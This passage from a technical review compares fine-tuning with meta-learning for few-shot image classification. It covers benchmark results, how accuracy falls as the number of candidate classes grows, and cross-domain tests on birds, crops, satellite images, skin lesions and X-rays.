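| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 56.2 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| tieredImageNet, 1-shot | 67.5 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 70.3 | 68.7 | 76.6 | 72.0 |
| FC-100, 1-shot | 36.8 | 38.3 | 43.2 | 41.1 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 73.3 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-shot | 82.9 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 83.8 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| FC-100, 5-shot | 49.7 | 57.2 | 57.6 | 55.5 |

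At one shot, almost all of the gain came from using the queries. On miniImageNet, plain fine-tuning raised the imprinted head's accuracy by 1.6 points to 57.73%, and using the queries raised it another 8 points to 65.73%. On tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS, plain fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy. Plain fine-tuning trailed MetaOptNet on three of the four benchmarks, so the claim that simple fine-tuning beat the state of the art at one shot depends on the queries, which MetaOptNet did not use.

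With five labeled examples per class, plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use the queries, improved on the imprinted head by 2 to 7 points. It beat MetaOptNet on three benchmarks and nearly tied it on miniImageNet. Adding the queries to fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

The five-shot comparison depends partly on the size of the backbone. Dhillon and colleagues also ran their baseline on ResNet-12, which is close to the slightly wider version MetaOptNet uses. With this smaller network, plain fine-tuning scored 74.80% on 5-shot miniImageNet, almost four points behind MetaOptNet, and 82.13% on CIFAR-FS, two points behind. It still led by two points on tieredImageNet and was level on FC-100. Dhillon and colleagues say that, in their experience, meta-learners are hard to tune on large networks. If so, ordinary pretraining has the practical advantage of being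 easier to scale up, but this doesn't show that it learns better with the same network.

Even with a four-layer network, their plain fine-tuning reached 49.43% on 1-shot miniImageNet, compared with 28.86% for Ravi and Larochelle's fine-tuned baseline. Better pretraining and a better initialization of the head raised accuracy by about twenty points without episodic training.

### Why a baseline is needed as a control

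A few-shot score depends on the backbone, the pretraining data, the augmentation, the classifier and, for a meta-learner, the training on episodes. To measure the effect of episodic training, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same. If ordinary pretraining reaches the same accuracy, even a high score is not evidence that meta-learning helped.

On 5-shot miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reported 68.20% accuracy for Prototypical Networks, 17 points above the baseline accuracy of 51.04% used at the time. When Chen and colleagues reran the comparison, the lead was 4 points with 20-way training episodes and 2 points with 5-way episodes. Most of the apparent benefit of training on episodes came from the weakness of the original baseline.

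A comparison understates the benefit of episodic training if the fine-tuning baseline has a larger backbone than the meta-learning method, and overstates it if the baseline is trained without data augmentation. A fair comparison uses the same network, data and tuning effort for both methods, which few of the early papers did.

Dhillon and colleagues intended their baseline as a reference for judging how far to trust the benchmarks. They do not advocate it as "*the* solution for few-shot learning", and they say that effective few-shot learning requires sophisticated meta-training, knowledge of how classes relate to each other, and domain adaptation. They also note that none of the baseline's ingredients is new.

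### Adding episodes after ordinary pretraining

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Baseline*, came close to the fair version of the experiment. (The Chen who was first author on the 2019 comparison is a different person.) Their Classifier-Baseline is a ResNet-12 with ordinary pretraining and a nearest-centroid classifier, so it corresponds to an imprinted head rather than to fine-tuning proper. Meta-Baseline starts from the same pretrained network and continues training on episodes, using the same nearest-centroid rule plus a trainable scale factor, so the difference between the two results shows what the episodic training adds.

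| 5-way accuracy (%) | Pretraining only | With episodes added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 58.91 | 63.17 | 4.26 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 77.76 | 79.26 | 1.50 |
| tieredImageNet, 1-shot | 68.07 | 68.62 | 0.55 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-shot | 83.74 | 83.74 | 0 |
| ImageNet-800, ResNet-50, 1-shot | 86.07 | 89.70 | 3.63 |
| ImageNet-800, ResNet-50, 5-shot | 96.14 | 96.14 | 0 |

ImageNet-800 uses 800 ImageNet classes for pretraining and the other 200 for testing. Training on episodes helped mainly in one-shot tasks. According to the study, the average of five images is already a good estimate of a class's centre, so training on episodes has less to improve.

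Training on episodes was a poor substitute for pretraining, though. When the same model trained on episodes from scratch, its accuracy on novel classes was 58.54% in 1-shot tasks and 74.95% in 5-shot tasks, compared with 63.33% and 80.02% with pretraining. The model without pretraining was slightly better on new images of the base classes. Similarly, during the episode stage of Meta-Baseline, few-shot accuracy on base classes could keep rising while accuracy on novel classes fell.

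If that is right, episodes should help more when the novel classes resemble the base classes. *Meta-Baseline* tested this directly by reshuffling the classes of tieredImageNet, which normally keeps broad categories apart, so that related classes could fall on both sides of the split. The gain from episodes at one shot rose from 0.76 to 2.81 points, and from 1.53 to 4.24 with only 64 base classes. This fits the 2019 result on CUB, where all the classes are birds and the meta-learners kept their one-shot lead. Class similarity therefore affects the comparison even when the domain doesn't change.

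### The MetaDL challenge

*Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* (El Baz, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which fifteen teams reached the final by beating a Prototypical Networks baseline. The organisers then ran the teams' programs on five unseen image datasets, one each from ecology, biomedicine, manufacturing, printed characters and remote sensing. On each dataset, a program could train on some classes for up to two hours before being tested on 5-way 5-shot tasks with other classes. The organisers ran each program three times and counted the worst result.

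The winning program, MetaDelta++, took an existing network pretrained on outside data and fine-tuned its deeper layers on the training classes by ordinary classification. At test time it discarded the classification head and compared queries with class prototypes. Its accuracy was between 92% and 99% on four datasets. It crashed on the fifth because the number of classes was hard-coded, and reached 93.9% there after the bug was fixed.

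According to the subtitle of the challenge report, "backbone fine-tuning without episodic meta-learning dominates". Fine-tuning here means further training on many images of the base classes before the few-shot tasks begin, not training on a task's 25 support images. The challenge is therefore evidence that ordinary classification training prepares a backbone better than episodic training does, but not that adapting the backbone within each task helps.

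Preparing the backbone mattered a great deal on some datasets. The runner-up fitted a logistic regression to each support set, using a vision transformer that others had trained on ImageNet without labels, and did no fine-tuning. It almost matched the winner on one dataset (97.9% against 98.3%) but scored far lower on another (41.9% against 99.0%).

The top teams agreed that pretrained backbones were essential and that training on episodes was not, but the ranking compares whole systems that differ in backbone, outside data and classifier, so it can't isolate the effect of not training on episodes. The two-hour limit per dataset probably also favoured entries that started from a pretrained network. El Baz and colleagues want future tests without pretrained backbones, to cover fields where none exist.

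### The reply from meta-learning's defenders

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) object that earlier comparisons mixed different architectures. They compared pretraining with MAML on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimiser for both and training every model to convergence. The pretrained model kept its backbone frozen and fitted a new last layer to each task. They measured the gap as an effect size, the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation across tasks.

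They also sorted the benchmarks by diversity, which they define as the average distance between numerical representations of a benchmark's tasks. Pretraining did better on low-diversity benchmarks, with an average effect size of 0.09, and MAML did better on high-diversity ones, with an average of 0.105. Both are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. In most of their experiments, one percentage point of accuracy corresponded to an effect size of about 0.06, so both average differences are less than two percentage points.

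Those averages are small because large differences cancel out. Among the low-diversity benchmarks, pretraining won 20 comparisons and MAML won 19, often by wide margins. Pretraining won by more than a standard deviation on textures, and the more exact version of MAML did so on birds. Diversity doesn't explain this pattern well. miniImageNet and CUB have almost the same diversity score, 0.119 and 0.120, yet pretraining mostly won on miniImageNet and MAML always won on CUB. MAML also won on the three least diverse benchmarks, where the diversity account predicts that pretraining should win. The study makes it hard to maintain that pretraining always wins, but it doesn't identify when each method is the better choice.

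Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025) followed this up on twelve datasets in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* and found that accuracy rises with diversity more consistently for MAML than for pretraining. They acknowledge not controlling for the amount of data. The stronger correlation also doesn't mean MAML is more accurate than pretraining.

A different objection concerns labels. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that ordinary pretraining has an unfair advantage because sorting images into all the base classes takes more annotation effort than sorting them into the few classes of an episode. They treat annotation as information. If annotators supply a total of $H$ units of information about $m$ images in $C$ classes, the expected number of correct labels is

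$$m'=\frac{m}{C}\,e^{H/m}.$$

The labels are random guesses when $H=0$ and all correct when $H=m\log C$. If annotators supply $\log 5$ of information per image, they can label every image correctly among 5 classes, but only 5 in 64 (about 8%) among 64 classes.

The argument is stronger for someone who is about to pay for labels than for the standard benchmarks, which are already fully labeled. Sampling episodes from these benchmarks also uses the full set of labels, because images across the whole collection must be grouped by class.

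Guan and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the error of both approaches. The bound for meta-learning is tighter when $C_2^2k<C_1$, where $C_1$ is the number of base classes, $C_2$ the number of classes per episode and $k$ the number of images per class in an episode, but a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. For 1-shot Omniglot, $C_2^2k$ is 50 and $C_1$ is more than 1,600, so the condition holds easily. On miniImageNet, which has 64 base classes, it barely holds at one shot. It fails at five shots, where even one query per class makes $k$ at least 6 and $C_2^2k$ at least 150.

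The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its bounds. With correct labels, the two approaches scored about the same on 1-shot miniImageNet, at 47.04% for ordinary pretraining and 46.81% for MAML. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, pretraining fell to 29.68% and MAML only to 37.51%. With the same amount of noise on Omniglot, pretraining scored 64.65% and MAML 80.72%. The noise affected every layer of the ordinary classifier, but in the meta-learners it mostly affected the head, which already changes from task to task. These results are a good reason to consider meta-learning when the training data is carelessly labelled.

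Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found that meta-learning also had an advantage on earthquake recordings when the network was small or the training data scarce. They compared fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network with first-order MAML and Reptile, using the same architectures and, where possible, the same settings. The meta-learners adapted faster and overfitted less, but this advantage shrank as the network or the amount of training data grew. They deliberately made the test tasks unlike the training tasks, so the result applies only loosely to the in-domain setting.

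### How much the resemblance itself contributes

All the in-domain scores, for both fine-tuning and meta-learning, depend on a large labelled collection of closely related classes. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) tried to measure how much this helps. They trained Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks on eight datasets, with different kinds of pretraining. Compared with no pretraining, pretraining on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points, and pretraining on a different domain raised it by 23.75 points. They call this 9.66-point difference an optimistic bias in the standard benchmarks, since someone with only five pictures of a rare class will often have no large collection of similar classes either.

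The size of that bias probably depends on their setup. Their in-domain models reached only 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, where Chen and colleagues' meta-learners had scored above 97% seven years earlier. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, pretraining on the best outside source beat in-domain pretraining, 72.6% to 61.7%. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues did not run the ordinary fine-tuning baseline, so their figures don't show whether fine-tuning would lose more or less accuracy than meta-learning when neither has related classes to train on.

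## How does accuracy fall as the number of candidate classes grows?

Nearly all the results so far come from tasks with five candidate classes, but someone identifying plants or insects may have to choose among hundreds. Each added class is another possible wrong answer, so accuracy falls. In a test that went up to 160 classes, one-shot accuracy fell by about nine percentage points each time the number of classes doubled.

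### From 5 to 160 classes

Dhillon and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images. They pretrained on the 7,491 classes with more than 1,000 images each and drew the test tasks from 13,007 other classes. The table compares the untrained head from support-based initialisation with transductive fine-tuning.

| Ways | Chance | Initialisation, 1-shot | Transductive, 1-shot | Initialisation, 5-shot | Transductive, 5-shot |
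|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 87.20% | 89.00% | 95.73% | 95.20% |
| 10 | 10% | 78.71% | 79.88% | 91.00% | 90.61% |
| 20 | 5% | 69.48% | 69.66% | 84.77% | 84.21% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 60.55% | 60.72% | 78.10% | 77.13% |
| 80 | 1.25% | 49.15% | 48.88% | 70.09% | 68.94% |
| 160 | 0.625% | 40.57% | 40.46% | 61.93% | 60.11% |

With one shot, the untrained head loses between 8.5 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy each time the number of classes doubles. Its accuracy with 160 classes is less than half its accuracy with 5, but chance accuracy falls much faster. The head is 4.4 times as accurate as random guessing with 5 classes, 14 times with 20 and 65 times with 160. A score of 40% is therefore a much stronger result on a 160-way task than on a 5-way task.

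With five shots, the first doubling of the number of classes lowers accuracy by 4.7 points and the last lowers it by 8.2. The extra examples raise accuracy by 8.5 points with 5 classes and by 21 points with 160, so most of their benefit doesn't appear in a 5-way test.

Dhillon and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that accuracy declines logarithmically with the number of classes. This can't hold indefinitely, because if one-shot accuracy kept falling nine points each time the number of classes doubled, it would reach zero at around 3,300 classes, and the test collection has four times that many.

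The rule also assumes that the added classes are chosen at random. The accuracy of Vinyals and colleagues' pretrained classifier fell by 28 points when the classes were dog breeds instead of a random selection, with the number of ways unchanged. The head in the table loses about as much between 5 ways and 40.

### Why accuracy doesn't fall faster

Accuracy would fall much more steeply if the true class outscored each of the other classes independently with the same probability $p$. A 5-way query has four other classes, so accuracy would be $p^4$, and the 5-way accuracy of 87.20% would imply that $p$ is about 0.966. A 160-way query has 159 other classes, so accuracy would be $0.966^{159}$, or about 0.4%, which is below the 0.6% expected from guessing.

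The error comes from giving every query the same probability $p$ that its correct class outscores a random wrong one. Suppose that half the query photographs are clear and have a $p$ of 1, while the other half are blurred and have a $p$ of 0.9. Accuracy is then 83% at 5 ways. At 160 ways it is 50%, because the classifier gets all the clear photographs right and almost every blurred one wrong. Raising the average $p$ of 0.95 to the 159th power would give 0.03%.

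Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, proved the general version. For a query $x$, let $C_x$ be the probability that the true class outscores one randomly chosen wrong class. Expected accuracy at $N$ ways is then

$$A(N)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[C_x^{\,N-1}\big].$$

Each $C_x$ is raised to the power before averaging, so queries with a $C_x$ very close to 1 keep accuracy up when $N$ is large. The result has two main conditions. First, the classes must be a random sample from a larger population, since otherwise the new classes could all be near-duplicates of the old ones. Second, the score for a class can depend only on the query and that class's own training examples. The researchers later called a classifier with this property "marginal".

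Support-based initialisation on a frozen backbone meets the second condition because each weight vector comes from one class's support images. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) gives one-shot learning as an example that meets it. Fine-tuning breaks the condition because the softmax loss makes each class's weights depend on all the other classes in the task.

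### A model with normally distributed scores

To get actual numbers out of the formula, we need to know how $C_x$ varies. A simple assumption is that every wrong class gets a score from a standard normal distribution, and the true class gets one from a normal distribution with the same spread but mean $d$. If the true class scores $s$, it beats one rival with probability $\Phi(s)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $s$. Averaging over $s$ gives

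$$A(N)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(s-d)\,\Phi(s)^{N-1}\,ds,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The only unknown is $d$, the distance between the true class and a typical rival in units of spread. The next table sets it from the 5-way figure alone and computes the rest. This is an illustration, and Dhillon and colleagues did not fit such a model.

| Ways | 1-shot, measured | Independent rivals | Normal scores, d = 2.42 | 5-shot, measured | Normal scores, d = 3.15 |
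|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 78.7% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 52.2% | 69.6% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| 40 | 60.6% | 26.3% | 59.8% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| 80 | 49.2% | 6.7% | 50.1% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| 160 | 40.6% | 0.4% | 41.0% | 61.9% | 67.4% |

For one shot, the model stays within a point of the measurements all the way to 160 ways, which is surprisingly good for a single fitted number. It also gives a reason why accuracy falls by a steady amount each time the number of classes doubles. The true class has to beat the highest-scoring rival, whose score averages about 1.0 with 4 rivals, 1.8 with 19 and 2.7 with 159. Each doubling raises this average by less than the one before, but it also moves the average towards the region around 2.42, where the true class's own scores are most common, so a rise of a given size overtakes more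 of them. The two effects roughly cancel over this range.

With five shots, the true class starts with a larger lead over the other classes. The first few doublings of the number of classes therefore lower accuracy only slightly, because the added classes outscore the true class only when its score is unusually low. Later doublings lower accuracy more. The model predicts this pattern but underestimates the loss, by 5.5 points at 160 ways. This may be because it doesn't account for classes that have a few very similar classes in the collection, which would rarely appear in the same 5-way task but often in the same 160-way one.

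Zheng and colleagues derived the same integral for an ideal classifier with high-dimensional data, and used it to predict accuracy on 400 characters of the Telugu script from tests with 20. They predicted 54.6% for a support vector machine and measured 54.5%. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, they predicted 76.9% and measured 60.1%. Naive Bayes meets the theorem's condition of scoring each class separately and the support vector machine does not, so meeting the condition does not guarantee that scores follow the normal curve. They considered their results too inconclusive to recommend any of their estimators for practical use.

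### Predicting a large task from a small one

Going in the other direction, from many classes to few, is much safer. Suppose that in a test with $K$ classes, the true class outscores $R$ of the $K-1$ rivals on some query. If the classifier is marginal, removing classes doesn't change the remaining scores, so the chance of getting this query right in a random $N$-way subset is

$$\binom{R}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K-1}{N-1}.$$

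A query whose true class the classifier ranks fourth out of 160 counts as an error at 160 ways, but the classifier would get it right in 92.6% of random 5-way tasks that include that class. Averaging this probability over all queries gives the accuracy at 5 ways, and the same calculation works for any other number of ways below 160, so one large test can replace a series of small ones.

Predicting accuracy for more classes than were sampled requires estimating how often a new class will be a stronger rival to the correct one than any in the sample. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) tested three methods for doing this on a 1,672-way 1-shot task, using frozen features from a pretrained face-recognition network. Each class was a person, with one labelled photograph and one query photograph. The best method had a typical error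 of 5.3 percentage points when extrapolating from 100 people and 2.4 points from 400.

That method estimates $C_x$ for each query by smoothing the scores of the wrong classes, then raises it to the required power. The smoothing is essential because without it, a query whose correct class outscores all 99 wrong classes in the sample would get a $C_x$ of exactly 1, and the method would predict that the query is classified correctly however many classes there are.

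Slavutsky and Benjamini train a small neural network to estimate $C_x$ from the scores, and check its estimates against the accuracy observed on smaller sets of classes. In simulations with up to 20 times the original number of classes, the median error was below five points in almost all settings. For a few-shot system, this suggests testing at the largest available number of ways and extrapolating from there, since a 5-way test gives little information about the rare, very similar classes that determine accuracy at 500 ways.

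### Some methods fall faster than others

The order of methods at 5 ways doesn't always hold at 20. Chen and colleagues tested their two baselines and three meta-learners on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with 5, 10 and 20 ways. They left out MAML because its head has a fixed number of outputs, so a version trained on 5-way tasks can't classify 20 classes. These are the results with ResNet-18:

| Method | 5-way | 10-way | 20-way | Loss from 5 to 20 ways |
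|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.27% | 55.00% | 42.03% | 32.2 points |
| Baseline++ | 75.68% | 63.40% | 50.85% | 24.8 points |
| Matching Networks | 68.88% | 52.27% | 36.78% | 32.1 points |
| Prototypical Networks | 73.68% | 59.22% | 44.96% | 28.7 points |
| Relation Networks | 69.83% | 53.88% | 39.17% | 30.7 points |

Baseline++, which scores classes by cosine similarity, led the plain Baseline by 1.4 points at 5 ways and by 8.8 at 20. Prototypical Networks went from slightly behind the Baseline to three points ahead. A gap also opened with the four-layer network, where Relation Networks and Baseline++ were nearly equal at 5 ways (66.60% and 66.43%), but Baseline++ led by more than four points at 20 (38.03% to 33.72%).

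Chen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is the spread of features within a class, which the cosine head is designed to reduce. An unusual photograph of a puffin has features some distance from the puffin average. In a 5-way task, there is often no other class in that direction, so the classifier still labels the photograph correctly. With 20 classes, another class is more likely to lie in that direction, so the same spread causes more errors.

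The score model also predicts that tighter classes help more when there are more classes to choose from. Less spread means a larger $d$, and raising $d$ from 2.42 to 2.52 adds 1.6 points at 5 ways, 3.0 at 20 and more than 3.5 at 160. When fitted to each baseline's 5-way score, the model predicts 51.3% for Baseline++ at 20 ways, close to the actual 50.85%. For the plain Baseline it predicts 49.4%, but the actual figure is 42.03%. The difference in $d$ therefore explains only about two of the nine points between them.

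The rest may come from the plain Baseline's trained linear head. A linear score depends on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, so queries from many other classes can be misassigned to a class with a long vector, and the number of these errors can grow with the number of classes. Cosine scores prevent this because they ignore length. Consistent with this explanation, Luo and colleagues found that the accuracy of logistic regression on frozen features held up relatively well as they added shots but dropped quickly as they added ways. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

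Chen and colleagues' second explanation is that the meta-learners had trained only on 5-way episodes, which differ from the 20-way test tasks. This probably explains some of the decline, since Snell and colleagues had found that training with more ways improves Prototypical Networks. But it can't be the main reason, because the plain Baseline was trained without episodes and still lost more accuracy than any of the meta-learners. Training on larger episodes also takes more memory. A 20-way episode with 5 support and 15 query images per class puts 400 images through the network at once, which can exceed the memory available for a deep backbone.

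For all the methods here, the novel classes came from the same collection as the base classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found in 2026 that pretraining on a different domain helps less when there are 20 candidate classes.

### More classes also mean more labelled images

Adding classes makes a task harder, but it also enlarges the support set. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled images, a 20-way 5-shot task has 100 and a 160-way 5-shot task has 800. A nearest-centroid classifier doesn't benefit from the extra images, because it computes each class average from that class's images alone. Full fine-tuning can benefit, since all the images contribute to the gradient for the shared backbone. For example, training on photographs of gulls and terns can make the backbone more sensitive to beak shape, which also helps identify puffins.

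Luo and colleagues tested this with a backbone pretrained on miniImageNet. They varied the number of classes per task (ways) at five shots, using other ImageNet classes and Quick Draw, a collection of sketches. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning had no significant advantage in small tasks, but its advantage increased as they added ways or shots. When they plotted its relative improvement over the nearest-centroid classifier against the total number of support images, the curves for different numbers of ways nearly coincided. This suggests that going from 5 to 20 ways at five shots increases the relative improvement about as much as going from 5 to 20 shots at five ways, because both give 100 support images.

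Fine-tuning's accuracy still falls as classes are added, but less than the nearest-centroid classifier's does. Standard benchmarks also differ widely in how many support images they provide for fine-tuning. A miniImageNet task has 5 or 25, whereas the average per task in Meta-Dataset ranges from 88.5 for Omniglot to 425.2 for Quick Draw.

The ImageNet-21k results seem to contradict this. With 800 support images (160 ways, five shots), transductive fine-tuning was still 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained head. Several differences could explain it. Dhillon and colleagues trained the whole network at one very small learning rate, while Luo and colleagues used separate rates for the backbone and head. A backbone pretrained on 7,491 classes also has less left to learn than one pretrained on 64. Finally, transductive fine-tuning has a second loss term.

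### Why the entropy term stops helping

That second term, the entropy of the query predictions, can outweigh the support loss when there are many classes. In the ImageNet-21k experiments, the entropy was divided by $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of classes, to correct for this. Even so, the one-shot accuracy gain shrinks from 1.8 points at 5 classes to nothing at 20 and above, and the five-shot accuracy deficit grows from 0.5 to 1.8 points.

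At 5 ways and one shot, the initial head classifies about 87% of the queries correctly, so the entropy term mostly reinforces correct predictions. At 160 ways, the head misclassifies about 59% of the queries. The support loss is supposed to correct these errors, but it can't if the entropy term dominates the updates.

This doesn't fully explain the table, however. Initial guesses are much better with five shots than with one, yet fine-tuning lowered accuracy more with five. The experiment has no results for fine-tuning on the support loss alone, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the queries.

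### Putting different ways on one scale

Because difficulty depends so much on the number of ways, Dhillon and colleagues proposed a measure of how hard an episode is, whatever its way and shot. A separate reference network, a ResNet-152 trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, supplies the features. Support-based initialisation then turns them into a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for the correct class of each query. Hardness is the average log-odds of a wrong answer over the query set $Q$:

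$$\Omega=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\log\frac{1-p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

If $z_k$ is the cosine score of class $k$, each term of this sum splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{1-p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\log(N-1)+\log\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq y}e^{z_k-z_y}\Big).$$

The first part depends only on the number of ways and rises from 1.39 at 5 ways to 5.07 at 160. The second part measures how well the true class stands out from the others, and it stays between −2 and 2 because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A 5-way task with very similar classes can therefore be as hard on this scale as a 20-way task with distinct ones.

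When Dhillon and colleagues plotted episodes with 5 to 160 ways together, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as hardness increased. Because the hardness formula contains $\log(N-1)$, this is largely the same finding as the logarithmic decline with way. They suggest testing a method at two ways, drawing a line through the results and comparing methods by the area under it. By that measure, transductive fine-tuning beat the untrained head on four benchmarks, including miniImageNet (208 to 194). It lost on ImageNet-21k (475 to 484), where its losses in other settings outweighed its one-shot gains at 5 and 10 ways.

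The hardness scale has some weaknesses. Among episodes with the same way and shot, accuracy falls more steeply with hardness than the overall line does, so two episodes of equal hardness but different ways can have different expected accuracy. The reference network's training data also includes the test classes of miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, so episodes from those datasets will tend to score as easier than they are for a network that wasn't trained on those classes. Dhillon and colleagues left comparing the scale with other measures to future work.

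## How far does accuracy fall when test tasks come from a different domain?

When the novel classes come from a different dataset than the base classes, how far accuracy falls depends heavily on the new dataset. On birds, a classifier pretrained on everyday photographs scores about 17 points lower than one pretrained on other birds. On chest X-rays, with five examples per class, it does little better than guessing. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate than meta-learning in these tests, but by less than the best-known figure suggests, and it is less accurate on handwritten characters.

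Researchers measure the drop in accuracy by changing either the pretraining data or the test tasks while keeping the other fixed. Changing the test tasks is more common because it needs only one pretrained network, but it mixes the effect of the new domain with the difficulty of the new tasks.

### From everyday photographs to birds

Chen and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks on either 100 bird classes from CUB or the 100 classes of miniImageNet, then tested both on 5-way 5-shot tasks with 50 other bird classes.

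| Method | Pretrained on birds | Pretrained on miniImageNet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.85% | 65.57% | 17.3 points |
| Baseline++ | 83.58% | 62.04% | 21.5 points |
| Prototypical Networks | 86.64% | 62.02% | 24.6 points |
| Relation Networks | 84.05% | 57.71% | 26.3 points |
| Matching Networks | 84.45% | 53.07% | 31.4 points |
| MAML | 83.47% | 51.34% | 32.1 points |

The baseline makes twice as many errors after the change of domain, but every other method loses more accuracy. The baseline scores lowest of the six methods when all are pretrained on birds, and highest when they are pretrained on miniImageNet.

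The shift from miniImageNet to CUB is mild, since both consist of colour photographs and miniImageNet includes a few birds, such as the robin and the house finch. miniImageNet also has about ten times as many images as the 100 CUB classes, but the extra images did not make up for the difference in subject.

Measured the second way, the baseline's drop in accuracy appears only half as large. After pretraining on miniImageNet's base classes, the baseline scores 74.27% on miniImageNet's novel classes, less than nine points above its score on birds. This comparison understates the drop because the bird tasks are easier than the miniImageNet tasks for a network with suitable features.

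Chen and colleagues then let the meta-learners adapt more at test time. They froze the features of Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks and trained a new softmax head, as in the baseline, and they gave MAML 100 gradient steps instead of a few. Matching Networks and MAML did much better on the cross-domain bird tasks, but Prototypical Networks could get worse when the domains were similar. Part of the baseline's advantage therefore came from how it adapts at test time rather than from its pretrained features.

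### Fine-tuning the whole network

The baseline in that comparison trains only the head. Nakamura and Harada ran the same kind of bird test but also updated the backbone, starting from an imprinted head. Their 5-shot results for three of the six networks they tried were:

| Network | No fine-tuning | Head only | Head and batch normalisation | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.11% | 60.26% | 68.19% | 71.83% |
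| ResNet-50 | 61.45% | 61.45% | 70.89% | 74.88% |
| VGG-16 | 59.84% | 65.56% | not applicable | 71.92% |

Without fine-tuning, VGG-16 scored 15.9 points lower on birds than on miniImageNet's novel classes. Training the head reduced this gap to 11.9 points, and fine-tuning the whole network reduced it to 6.9. For the five ResNets, the gap was 11–17 points before fine-tuning and 5–6 points after. Fine-tuning the whole network helped much more when the domain changed, adding twelve points to VGG-16's accuracy on birds but only three on miniImageNet.

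The type of head also mattered. When an ordinary linear head replaced the imprinted one, full fine-tuning of the two largest ResNets did slightly worse than training only their heads.

These gaps compare different test tasks, so they probably understate the loss. ResNet-18 reached 71.83% with full fine-tuning, six points above Chen and colleagues' baseline but eleven points below that baseline's accuracy after pretraining on birds. Nakamura and Harada also chose the learning rate and the number of epochs on 50 other bird classes. Someone with only 25 labelled photographs from a new domain can't tune them this way.

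### From diseased crops to chest X-rays

Guo, Codella and colleagues (2020) introduced the BSCD-FSL benchmark in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* because earlier cross-domain tests used only natural photographs. They ordered its four target datasets by how many features of ordinary photographs each one lacks. The first contains natural images of a specialised subject, diseased crops. Satellite images lack perspective, skin lesion images lack both perspective and natural scenes, and chest X-rays lack perspective, natural scenes and colour.

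All the methods used a ResNet-10 trained on miniImageNet's base classes. The tests were 5-way, with 5, 20 or 50 examples per class, and used the same 600 episodes for every method. Each cell below shows percent accuracy with 5 examples per class, then with 50.

| Method | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, trained head | 69.7 → 86.6 | 58.0 → 71.7 | 37.9 → 50.9 | 21.8 → 26.2 |
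| Matching Networks | 66.4 → 58.5 | 64.5 → 54.4 | 36.7 → 54.6 | 22.4 → 22.1 |
| Relation Networks | 69.0 → 85.1 | 61.3 → 74.9 | 39.4 → 49.3 | 23.0 → 28.5 |
| MetaOptNet | 68.4 → 91.8 | 64.4 → 83.6 | 36.3 → 54.8 | 22.5 → 29.4 |
| MAML (5-shot only) | 78.1 | 71.7 | 40.1 | 23.5 |
| Prototypical Networks | 79.7 → 90.8 | 73.3 → 80.5 | 39.6 → 52.0 | 24.1 → 29.3 |
| Frozen backbone, trained head | 87.5 → 96.6 | 75.7 → 86.6 | 43.6 → 57.3 | 25.4 → 36.0 |
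| Whole network fine-tuned | 89.3 → 97.7 | 79.1 → 90.9 | 48.1 → 66.5 | 26.0 → 35.5 |
| Fine-tuned with query statistics | 90.6 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 92.0 | 49.7 → 67.2 | 26.1 → 36.8 |

Fine-tuning is the most accurate method on every target, but its lead on X-rays has little practical value. With five examples per class, the fine-tuned network classifies 26% of X-rays correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. With 50 examples per class, or 250 labelled X-rays in all, it still gets almost two out of three wrong.

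Guo and colleagues tried several versions of fine-tuning. Averaged over the four targets and three shot levels, a frozen backbone with a trained head scored 64.2%. Updating the backbone as well raised accuracy to between 67.2% and 67.4%, whether they updated the last layer, the last two, the last three or all of them. The gain over freezing was largest on skin lesions, at nine points with 50 examples, and roughly zero on X-rays. A transductive version, which computes batch normalisation statistics from the query images, averaged 68.1%.

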